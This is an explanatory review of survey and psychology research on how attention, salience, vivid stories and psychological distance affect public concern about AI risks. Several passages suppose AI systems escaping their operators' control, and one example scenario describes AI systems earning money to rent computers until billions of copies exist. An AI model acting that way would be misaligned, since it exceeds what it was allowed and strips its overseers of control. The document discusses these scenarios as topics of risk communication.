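# How attention and salience shape public responses to AI risk communication

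## Attention, salience and concern: what they mean and how they are measured

Researchers who study public responses to AI risk communication examine whether people notice warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), how much they worry, whether the issue affects how they vote, and whether they change anything in their own lives. The field draws on psychology, political science and communication research. Scholars developed most of its ideas by studying nuclear power, climate change, crime and disease, and only recently began to test them on AI.

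Warnings about AI range from present harms to existential risk. Present harms are those AI already causes or is about to cause, such as biased hiring software, fraud with cloned voices, lost jobs, or chatbots that harm children. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Large cyberattacks fall between the two, as do AI systems that escape their operators' control without causing such a catastrophe. "Concern about AI" can refer to any of these, so a survey figure for it means little without the wording of the question.

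In September 2026, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table for the same month, 1% of Americans gave an answer in "Advancement of computers/technology", the table's closest category to AI. Much of this gap arises because Quinnipiac measured concern about a particular risk, while Gallup measured which problems people name when asked what is wrong with the country.

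### The terms

Attention is what people notice, read, search for or follow at a given time. For example, a parent scrolling through the news stops at a story about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, and reads it to the end. Salience is how far something stands out and comes to mind compared with what surrounds it. The headline caught her partly because it looked so unlike the budget news around it. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk when someone asks about it directly. If a pollster calls that evening and asks whether AI worries her, she says yes, very much. Political scientists use "issue salience", or priority, to mean how high people place an issue among all public problems. Prices rank above chatbots for this parent, so in November she votes for the candidate who talked about grocery prices. She also took action on the night she read the story,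 by removing the app from her son's phone.

People can skip steps between attention and action, so measuring one of these outcomes does not measure the others. The parent acted at home without giving AI any priority as a voter. Her neighbour may think AI is the gravest problem of our time and do nothing about it. Support for a policy is also separate. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and people can favour a rule about something they rarely think about.

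The word "salience" can be confusing because psychologists and political scientists use it differently. In psychology, something is salient if it stands out, like a red coat in a crowd of grey ones. Political scientists call health care salient because voters rank it near the top of their concerns year after year, even though it seldom surprises anybody. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how campaigners might mobilise the public over AI, uses both senses. It defines salience as an issue's rank among the problems that the public thinks important, but also describes mortality as being "made salient", meaning only that something has reminded people of death. It is safest to use "salience" alone for what stands out, and "issue salience" or "priority" for the rank.

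### Measuring attention

The cheapest measure of attention is search volume, the number of times people type a phrase into a search engine. It records what people did each day, without relying on them to remember it or admit it to an interviewer. Trippenbach and colleagues used it to argue that famous warnings had little effect on attention. They report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides that followed conversations with chatbots.

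A flat line for a single search phrase is weak evidence that nothing caught people's attention, although a sudden jump in searches is good evidence that something did. The result depends on the phrase the researcher picks, and someone frightened by the extinction statement might have typed "will AI kill us" or the name of a scientist who signed it. Search tools usually report volume relative to a peak, so "near zero" can mean only that one week was far busier than the rest. The people who search also have different reasons for doing so (they include students with essays, journalists and investors), and someone who has heard enough about a story from television has no reason to look it up.

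Pollsters can also ask people how closely they follow a subject or how much they have thought about it. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), a July survey by the Pew Research Center, found that 39% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans had thought a lot about the coming election. People tend to overstate their attention when answering such questions, since following the news is respectable. Differences between groups or dates are more reliable than the individual percentages, provided that people exaggerate by about the same amount each time.

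### Measuring concern

Concern has the most data. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five American surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data. All five use probability samples, meaning the pollster selects people at random instead of taking whoever signs up on a website. Roser left out opt-in polls because their results can be unreliable. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

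In all five surveys, more Americans were negative about AI than positive. Pew found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio of the first group to the second was about two to one. Quinnipiac found in March that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. In an October survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

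The positive share ranges from 9% to 34% depending on the question, while the negative share is nearly the same in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys. Much of this difference comes from the middle option. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. The questions also differ in that Pew asked about a feeling and Quinnipiac about a forecast, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the middle option. Still, any single figure for how many Americans "like" AI reflects the answer format as well as their opinion.

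The 73% in Quinnipiac's September question on survival needs similar care. It combines the 38% who were "very concerned" with the 35% who were "somewhat concerned"; 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The question was "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Because it includes both "could" and "potentially", even someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". Roser glosses the result as most Americans believing "there is a risk", which is fair in that weak sense, but Quinnipiac did not ask respondents how likely they thought the threat was. The interviews also came shortly after a burst of public warnings about rogue AI agents. When asked to choose, 52% of the same respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI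 agents doing so.

British answers are milder, and many people again take a middle position. The national statistics office, ONS (2026), surveyed 3,510 people in June and found that 38% thought AI brings more risks than benefits, 13% thought the reverse, and 43% saw the two as equal. When asked how AI could make their own lives worse, 81% chose the difficulty of telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of their personal data without consent, and 63% a greater chance of cybercrime, all of which are present harms.

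All prompted questions of this kind share a bias that careful wording cannot remove, because naming AI makes respondents think about it even if they had not done so for weeks. The questions also don't require respondents to rank their concerns. A person can report being very concerned about AI, microplastics, the national debt and the state of the roads without ever saying which concerns them most.

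### Measuring priority

Pollsters measure priority in several formats, and AI's standing depends heavily on which one they pick.

In the least demanding format, people rate each issue on a list separately. Ratings are generally high because people can call every issue important. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and that majorities said the same of democracy, healthcare, education, immigration and foreign policy. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October, a sizeable minority, 35%, counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living and 64% for the Iran war, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

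Gallup also asked voters to rate issues in October. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. According to EconoTimes, 47% of registered voters rated the situation in Iran "extremely important" to their vote, and 30% said the same of data-center construction, the most local and physical form of AI. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, gives 50% each for the economy and health care on the same scale, with the same order at the top, but doesn't name the pollster. If these figures all come from the Gallup poll, data centers trailed the leading issues by 20 points, much less than AI in general trailed the economy in the AP-NORC poll.

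A stricter format makes people choose a single item from a list. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1,500 likely voters in closely fought districts picked the issue that Congress should make its top priority. Only 1% picked AI. Housing also got 1%, although housing costs almost certainly trouble more voters than that. When people can pick only one issue, nearly all of them choose a broad one over a narrow one, so a low share doesn't mean that few people are concerned.

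The last format gives respondents no list, so they must name issues themselves. Researchers generally prefer it for measuring priority because the answers show what is already on people's minds. In the July Pew survey, Daniller and colleagues asked voters which one issue they most wanted to hear candidates for Congress discuss. The economy drew 29% of answers, government ethics 9% and immigration 7%. AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. Gallup's version has the longest record. Gallup (2026) gives the wording for its July telephone poll of 1,200 adults as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Staff sort the replies into categories, and respondents can mention more than one problem, so the percentages add up to 133%. Computers and technology drew less than half a percent that month and 1% in August and September, which is about 12 people in a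 sample of 1,200.

| What American respondents did | AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Said how concerned they were that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | 73% concerned | none |
| Judged issues one by one as important to their vote (AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes) | 35% | economy 85% |
| Picked one top priority for Congress from a list (Navigator Research, May) | 1% | government corruption 15% |
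| Named one issue for candidates to discuss, no list (Daniller and colleagues, July) | under 4% | economy 29% |
| Named the country's most important problem, no list (Gallup, September) | 1%, all technology | government 30% |

The open question measures both how important an issue is and how much trouble it is causing. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Gallup's respondents mentioned some economic problem, compared with only 10% in January 2020. Americans still cared about the economy in 2020, but it was no longer a problem. Small issues also get few mentions when people have larger ones to name. In September 2026, the environment, pollution and climate change together got 1%, the same as technology, and few people would take that as proof that Americans are indifferent to the climate.

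Sorting survey answers into categories can also hide worry about AI. Someone who answers "jobs" because they expect AI to take theirs is counted under unemployment. This could matter in Britain, where the share of adults calling employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. In the June 2026 survey, nearly half of adults under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. ONS draws no link between the two findings, and a weak labour market would produce the same rise without AI. Some worry about AI is probably counted under other categories, but nobody knows how much.

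Question format explains only part of the gap between concern and priority. It accounts for much of the fall from 35% to 1%, since people can rate any number of issues as important but must choose when asked to name one. It cannot explain the 50-point gap between AI and the economy in the AP-NORC poll, where the same respondents judged both issues in the same way and could have marked both. Other countries show a similar pattern. British adults could select as many important issues as they liked, and most often chose the cost of living (88%), the National Health Service (78%) and the economy (70%); AI is not among the eight issues that the ONS bulletin names. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Around 60% were concerned about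 losing control of AI, yet respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper calls this ranking "unprompted", which is hard to reconcile with a comparison of set items. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to raise AI's priority, but their finding agrees with those of pollsters who have no such aim.

Voters can hold firm views on an issue they would not name as the country's main problem, so a low-ranked issue can still hurt politicians. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share for any of the twelve issues on its list.

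### Reading an effect

Polls give levels. To learn whether a message changes anything, researchers need a comparison, and they usually report the result in standard deviations (SD). The SD is the usual spread of answers in a sample, and dividing by it puts studies with different scales into one unit:

effect = (average of the group that saw the message − average of the group that did not) ÷ SD

Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 0 to 100, the standard deviation (SD) is 25, and the average is 50 without the message and 59 with it. The effect is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 64% of the people who saw the message score above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. An effect of 0.1 SD gives 54%, 0.2 gives 58%, and 0.5 gives 69%. Most of the 64% would have scored above that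 average without seeing it, so the figure is not the share of people whom the message persuaded. The two groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen person from the message group outscores a randomly chosen person from the other group only 60% of the time.

The same shift in opinion can change a poll result by a lot or a little, depending on where people start. If worry follows a bell curve and everyone past a certain point says they are "concerned", a shift of 0.36 SD would raise the concerned share from 73% to about 83%. On a similar curve for priority, where only the top 1% would name AI as the country's main problem, an equal shift would raise that share to about 2.5%, or from 12 people to 30 in a poll of 1,200. A message could therefore raise concern substantially but barely change Gallup's table, even if it moved priority by the same amount, which there is no particular reason to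 expect.

How a researcher measures a change in opinion matters as much as the size of the change. If polls taken before and after a campaign differ, the difference may have causes other than the campaign. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* shows that the share of Americans who named immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February. By May it was 8%. A group that ran an immigration campaign that winter could have claimed credit for the doubling, and a group that started in February could have concluded that its work backfired. Pollsters also sometimes change their surveys. The share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 25% in August 2024 to 38% in June 2026. That rise is too large to dismiss, but in the meantime ONS had changed the definition of AI that it shows people before they answer.

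A randomised experiment addresses this problem by assigning people at random to read either the message or something unrelated, then asking everyone the same questions at the same time. Outside events such as a war, a scandal or a new chatbot reach both groups alike, so the difference between the groups' average answers estimates the effect of the message, with a chance error that shrinks as the groups grow. Opt-in samples are less of a problem here than in a poll because both groups come from the same pool, though the effect may be larger or smaller among people who would never join a survey panel. Because the researcher gives the message to people who might have scrolled past it at home, the experiment can show how a warning affects those who read it, but not how many would have read it on their own.

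## Vivid stories, single victims and what comes easily to mind

People who want to raise concern about a risk are often told to tell a story about one person, with plenty of concrete detail, and to keep the statistics in the background. This advice draws on three ideas from psychology: people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, vivid information persuades better than dry information, and one named victim moves people more than many anonymous ones. Psychologists have retested all three, with mixed results. A team led by Tabi Ward tested the last two on AI and summarised its results in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*.

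### Judging by what comes to mind

Someone asked how common divorce is in their town will probably have no figures, so they think of couples they know who have split up. If several come to mind quickly, they say that divorce is common. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut the availability heuristic. People judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They don't need to actually recall the examples, because a sense of how hard it would be is enough. The shortcut mostly works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it misleads people when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

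Fame can make names easier to recall and so make them seem more numerous. Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some recordings had 19 names of very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 of less famous men. On others, the men were the famous ones. Listeners who tried to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones, but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 listeners were asked only whether they had heard more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

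In a better-known experiment from the same paper, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including R and K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that start with R are easier to think of than words with R in third place, such as "car", and 105 people judged first place more common for most of the letters. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2016 project replicated the result with about 2,900 people, whose average answer leaned towards first place by half a standard deviation.

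The same effect is harder to establish for real dangers. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, which of two causes of death was more common in the United States. At the time, stroke killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined. Only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose stroke, and the students judged, on average, that accidents killed 25 times as many people as stroke. Most of the students also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

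In another experiment, the researchers told a group of students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes.

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
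| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students' estimates contain two errors. First, they guessed far too high for rare causes of death and far too low for common ones. This has little to do with drama and probably happens with any list of very unequal quantities. Second, after allowing for that error, they guessed twice as many homicides as their own general pattern would predict, and a third as many deaths from diabetes. Their actual figure for homicide was less than half the true one, so when people cite this research to say that the public "overestimates" murder, they mean compared with other causes that kill a similar number of people.

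Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage biased people's judgments of how common different causes of death are. In 184 days of the local newspaper, they counted 278 reported deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed more people than homicide. They also told people about the biases and asked them to avoid these errors, but this did not help.

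For decades this was the standard example of how news coverage distorts people's sense of risk. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, noticed that the original paper had never tested the pattern statistically. Pachur tested it and added two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death. The media covered dramatic deaths disproportionately in all three datasets, but people's estimates were skewed toward those deaths only in the 1978 data. The pooled results were about seven times as likely under the hypothesis that people misjudged dramatic and quiet deaths equally as under the hypothesis that they did not. In every dataset, the number of deaths from each cause that people could recall in their own social circle predicted their estimates.

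So people may well judge frequency by what comes to mind while giving less weight to examples they know came from the news. If so, having a cousin who lost money to a cloned voice would raise someone's estimate of how common AI fraud is more than a month of headlines would. The argument is weaker for dangers that nobody they know has experienced, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control, because people may have only news reports and films to go on. Pachur also measured only how many deaths people thought there were, so coverage could still change how much they worry or which problems they think matter most.

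### Ease of recall and number of examples

The experiment with famous names doesn't show whether listeners judged by how easily names came to mind or by how many they remembered, because they remembered about 50% more famous names than obscure ones. If they went by the number, the availability heuristic would be unsurprising, since people obviously judge from what they remember.

Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, tested whether people judge themselves by how many examples they recall or by how easily they recall them. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively. Some had to find 6 examples, which is easy, and others had to find 12, which is hard. Women who listed 12 assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than those who listed 6 (5.2 against 6.3 on a ten-point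 scale), even though they had recalled more evidence of assertiveness. Among those who described unassertive acts, the women who listed 12 rated themselves as more assertive (6.2) than those who listed 6 (5.2). Apparently the women took the difficulty of finding examples as a sign that they were not that sort of person.

Each group had only nine or ten women, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second experiment, with 158 students, produced the same pattern with smaller differences. In a third, which Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe, participants could blame distracting music for their difficulty recalling examples. They then based their judgments on how much they had recalled, and rated themselves as more assertive after 12 examples than after 6.

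*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) pooled 263 studies that used this design and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the number of examples requested and the later judgment, or about half an SD. Small studies with null results often go unpublished, and two standard corrections for this lowered the estimate to between 0.16 and 0.19, or 0.3 to 0.4 SD. How easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must also contribute.

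Large direct replications of the original experiment have been less successful. *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context* (2021) reports an attempt with 661 people that found no effect on how assertive participants thought they were. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative American sample and replicated all but the one on ease of retrieval. Weingarten and Hutchinson's average included data from that research team and still showed an effect. But a correction for missing studies is a guess about unseen work, and a failed replication with several hundred people deserves more weight than many small successful ones.

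Given this record, campaigners have little reason to expect that asking an audience for one example of AI going wrong will work better than asking for ten, even though the 1991 paper might suggest it. The experiments also don't apply to the ordinary case, in which the message supplies the examples and the audience doesn't have to recall any.

### Whether vivid information persuades

Vivid information is concrete, easily pictured and emotionally engaging. *Beyond the Obvious*, a paper on vividness in decision-making, takes this definition from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, who argued in 1980 that vivid information has more influence than it deserves. They reasoned, sensibly, that people would notice a vivid account more, think about it longer and remember it better, so it would come to mind more easily when they made a judgment.

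Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the idea. Vivid messages were often easier to remember, but their readers mostly ended up with the same opinions as readers of dull ones. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise report that experiments frequently found no effect, though vividness helped in some and did harm in others.

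In *Detecting and Explaining Vividness Effects in Attitudinal Judgments* (1984), they tested an explanation for these mixed results, that a vivid message makes people think of other things they already know about the subject. The message becomes more persuasive if those things favour it and less persuasive if they count against it. This could matter a good deal for AI. A description of a hospital system that turns down a sick man's claim may remind readers of their own insurer, while a description of machines hunting down the survivors of a war may remind them of a film they know is fiction. Nobody can tell which associations a vivid image will bring up without testing it on the intended audience.

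In 1997 Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss pooled experiments that compared stories with statistics and found statistics slightly more persuasive, by a correlation of about 0.10, or 0.2 SD. In 2015 Simon Zebregs and colleagues found that in health communication, statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. A meta-analysis led by Traci Freling in 2020 found that stories were more persuasive when people were emotionally involved, for instance because the threat was severe or concerned their own health, and that statistics were more persuasive otherwise. On that evidence, a story about a chatbot that harmed a child should suit an audience of parents, but there is less reason to expect a story about a biased hiring program to persuade people with secure jobs.

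Participants in all these experiments read whatever the researchers gave them, so the results may miss the main benefit of vividness. Outside the laboratory, a vivid message could get far more attention without being any more convincing to those who read it. Taylor and Thompson made a related point by distinguishing vividness from salience. Things that stand out from their surroundings do influence judgment fairly reliably in experiments, because they draw attention away from whatever is next to them, so a lurid story has this advantage only when the messages around it are plain.

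### One victim and many

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to respond more strongly to one named person than to a group or a statistic. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published the best-known experiment on it in 2007. They paid participants five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of it to a charity for hungry children. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read figures about millions of people short of food in several African countries gave $1.14. A third group read about Rokia and the figures together and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics removed most of the extra giving that Rokia's story had produced.

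The researchers thought that people feel immediate sympathy for one child, but that figures make them calculate, which dampens the feeling. In another experiment, they first put some participants in a calculating frame of mind. Those participants gave less to Rokia but no more to the millions of people described by the figures.

The gap between $2.38 and $1.14 is large, but later research has found much smaller effects or none. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the studies in a 2016 meta-analysis, the average correlation was 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. The effect was larger when the message showed a photograph of a single child who was poor and could not be blamed for it, conditions that charity advertisements often meet but most AI risks do not. In 2023 Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no difference between the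 single victim and the statistics. In general, it is reasonable to expect an effect between zero and 0.1 SD. All of this work also concerns help for a victim, and someone can give two dollars to Rokia without becoming more worried about famine.

People's feelings also hardly grow with the number of victims. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Presumably people in each group pictured a single bird covered in oil and based their answer on that image. With human lives, too, each additional life at risk adds less to people's response than the one before, and in some experiments on giving, sympathy began to fall as soon as there were two children instead of one.

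Warnings about human extinction involve the largest possible death toll. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied how people judge such a loss. They described three outcomes to people in Britain and the United States: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everybody. They asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. Only about a quarter chose the second. About three-quarters chose it when told that humanity would otherwise go on to a very long and very good future.

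The arithmetic doesn't support numbness about large numbers as an explanation for the first answer. If only people now alive count, the step from no deaths to 80% dying is four times as large as the step from 80% to everyone, so the majority counted correctly. They left out everyone who might have lived later, but most took those people into account once somebody mentioned them. Schubert and colleagues also found that more people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans. They suggest that with humans, people think so much about the victims of the catastrophe that they overlook the loss of the future.

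### The Ward experiment on AI stories

Ward's team wrote short stories about AI risks, including bias in facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the extent of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them so that the versions matched on features such as length and tone. They recruited 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story.

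Concern rose after every story, and it rose more after those with an individual victim. Readers of the statistics ended up less concerned than readers of the individual's story (total effect b = −.06, SE = .03, p = .016).

That figure is hard to interpret without the response scale, which the published summary omits, but we can also estimate the size of the effect from the p-value. With two equal groups drawn from 1,794 people, p = .016 corresponds to a difference of about 0.11 SD, or less if the analysis adjusted for how concerned people were beforehand. In a poll where 73% of people said they were concerned, a shift of 0.11 SD would raise the share to about 77%.

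This effect is small, about what Lee and Feeley's average for charitable giving would predict, and it is only the difference between two ways of telling the same story. Reading any of the stories may have raised concern by a larger amount, but the summary includes no figure for that rise and no mention of a group that read about something unrelated. Without such a group, some of the rise could come from being asked the same question twice by researchers who obviously care about AI risk.

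Participants' ratings of how vivid their story was accounted for −.04 of the −.06 effect. How controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none of it (.002). The remaining −.02 was too small to distinguish from zero, so the team describes vividness as fully explaining the effect.

The summary is inconsistent about which stories were more vivid. In the text, participants rated the individual stories as more vivid, but a figure caption reports the opposite. Switching from an individual to statistics lowered concern through its effect on vividness. If vividness raises concern, as the team concludes, the statistical versions must have been less vivid, which means the text is correct. The caption also codes the two versions as 0 and 1, while the text uses 1 and 2, so someone probably swapped the labels when drawing the figure.

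A more serious doubt is whether vividness caused the concern. The researchers controlled which version a person read, but not how vivid that person found it. People may call a story vivid because it frightened them, and those with strong imaginations may rate both vividness and concern highly. An experiment could test this by varying vividness independently of the number of victims, for instance by describing a single victim in two flat sentences in one version and a whole town in detail in another. For now, the study directly supports the advice to use an identifiable victim, although the effect is small. The advice to make the story vivid rests on the researchers' interpretation of why an identifiable victim works.

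### Harms that have no victims yet

Nobody has died in an AI takeover, so a writer who wants to follow this advice has no real victim like Rokia to describe. Ward's team acknowledges this difficulty. The most compelling of its stories was the only hypothetical one, about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. The others came from news reports. A story evidently does not have to be true to have an effect. But this one differed from the others in many other ways. It involved a horrible death and a deliberate killer, and a true story with both might have been even more compelling.

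The availability heuristic gives a theoretical reason to think that imagined harms can affect how likely people judge a risk to be. Tversky and Kahneman applied it to examples people construct as well as those they remember, as when someone judges whether a politician will lose an election by thinking of ways he might lose support. A person asked about catastrophe from AI can do the same, and will find it more likely if some route to it is easy to picture. If so, it would help for a communicator to describe a sequence of events that readers can follow, whether or not it ends with a victim.

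Ward's team makes a similar recommendation. Its poor example is a thought experiment in which someone asks an AI to make a second strawberry identical to the first down to its cells, which leaves most readers wondering where the danger is. The team prefers an example in which AI systems that can do human work earn money with it and rent more computers, until there are billions of copies. The second example is easier to follow, though the team tested neither. It contains no victim, and its most striking element is a very large number, so the experiment on victims and statistics does not support it.

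Concrete scenarios can also make people's estimates less accurate. Adding detail to a prediction makes it less likely to come true as described, but can make it feel more likely. In 1983 the two psychologists who named the availability heuristic reported testing this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second event is a special case of the first and cannot be more probable, but the second group's estimate was about three times as high. A detailed story of how AI ends the world may raise people's estimates in the same way, without giving them any more reason to believe it.

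Some people who write about AI takeover suspect that a specific scenario backfires, because readers find one step they don't believe and dismiss the whole risk. In Kisielius and Sternthal's account of vividness, a scenario can persuade or backfire depending on what it brings to the reader's mind. Readers who strongly distrust AI companies may supply missing details themselves, while those who think of AI as a program for writing emails may look for flaws. How remote a takeover feels in time and likelihood (its psychological distance) could also sway a reader either way.

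Campaigners can also use real people whom current AI has harmed instead of inventing victims. Their stories plainly draw attention, as the jump in searches for "AI regulation" after reports of suicides linked to chatbots suggests. It is less certain which risks readers then worry about. A mother who reads about a boy and a chatbot learns something about chatbots and children, and has a good reason to check her son's phone. To become worried about human extinction, she needs a further argument, for example that the company could not control what its product said and will have no better control over a more powerful one.

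Schubert and colleagues' experiments point to a further problem with stories about victims, real or invented. People who thought about extinction mostly thought about those who would die in it, so it seemed only somewhat worse than a catastrophe with survivors. A vivid account of a death by nerve agent also directs attention to those who die. A description of the future that would be lost led most participants to see extinction as different in kind, and that description has no identifiable victims.

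## Distant and abstract harms

An AI takeover has no victims yet, lies in the future and may never happen, which makes it psychologically distant. Experiments on other topics suggest that it is easier to make a risk feel close than to change what people want done about it, and the best-known theory of psychological distance has done badly in recent tests. These findings cast doubt on what campaigners often assume, that distance explains why people don't respond to warnings about a takeover and that bringing the danger closer would help.

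### Four kinds of distance

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory and reviewed it in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010). They measure an event's distance from oneself, here and now. In a passage that *Climate Change From a Distance* quotes, they list four dimensions of this distance: when the event occurs, where, to whom (it may happen to strangers) and whether it occurs at all.

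Trope and Liberman's central claim is that people construe, or picture, an event more abstractly the further away it is in time, space, social distance or likelihood. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a friend's wedding. A year before, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the same guest thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

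The four questions are a useful way to compare AI risks, regardless of how distance affects people's thinking. The table lists the answers for a parent with a teenage son and an office job.

| | A chatbot harms a teenager | AI takes her own job | People lose control of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Already in the news | Perhaps within a few years | Perhaps in a few years, perhaps in decades |
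| Where | In homes like hers | At her own desk | Everywhere, starting in a data center she has never seen |
| To whom | Possibly her son | Herself | Everyone, but nobody in particular |
| Whether | Families have reported cases; unlikely for any one child | Companies have made AI-related cuts; uncertain for her | No such catastrophe has happened, and experts disagree about the odds |

For this parent, the chatbot is close in nearly every way. A reader without children would see it as much more distant. Loss of control is an odd case. A catastrophe that kills everybody would reach her home and the people she loves, so it is remote mostly in the sense described in the last row of the table.

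Forecasts of very advanced AI within a few years bring the risk closer only in time. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, describes AI systems rapidly improving themselves within a couple of years. A reader who accepts the date still knows nobody who has experienced anything like this, and she can't infer from the date whether a catastrophe would follow. Trope and Liberman, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Near-Far Summary*, make the general point that something that happened long ago need not have happened far away or to a stranger, and need not be improbable.

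They add that people respond to the four distances in similar ways. The post goes further and suggests that near things bring other near things to mind. If so, an early date might also make the catastrophe seem more likely. But a reader who finds three years absurdly soon could just as well take the whole warning less seriously.

### How well the theory has held up

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked people to imagine doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year. *Personal relevance affects the perceived immorality of politically-charged threats* gives the example of moving into a new apartment. People who imagined moving next year were more likely to think of it as starting a new life, while those who imagined moving tomorrow were more likely to think of it as packing and moving boxes. The effect was 0.92 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research.

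Calderon and colleagues repeated that experiment and a 2006 experiment on spatial distance, and designed two similar ones for the other distances. The study involved 11,775 people, most of them young, across 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. In each experiment, participants chose between an abstract and a concrete description of the same action.

| Kind of distance | Original effect (SD) | Effect in the 78 laboratories (SD) |
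|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Place | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | no direct original | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | no direct original | 0.03 |

Whether participants imagined the distant or the near future had little effect on how abstractly they described things. On average, those who imagined the distant future chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and those who imagined the near future chose 9.09. Participants had registered the difference in distance, since the groups differed by 1 to 2 SD on the questions that checked for it.

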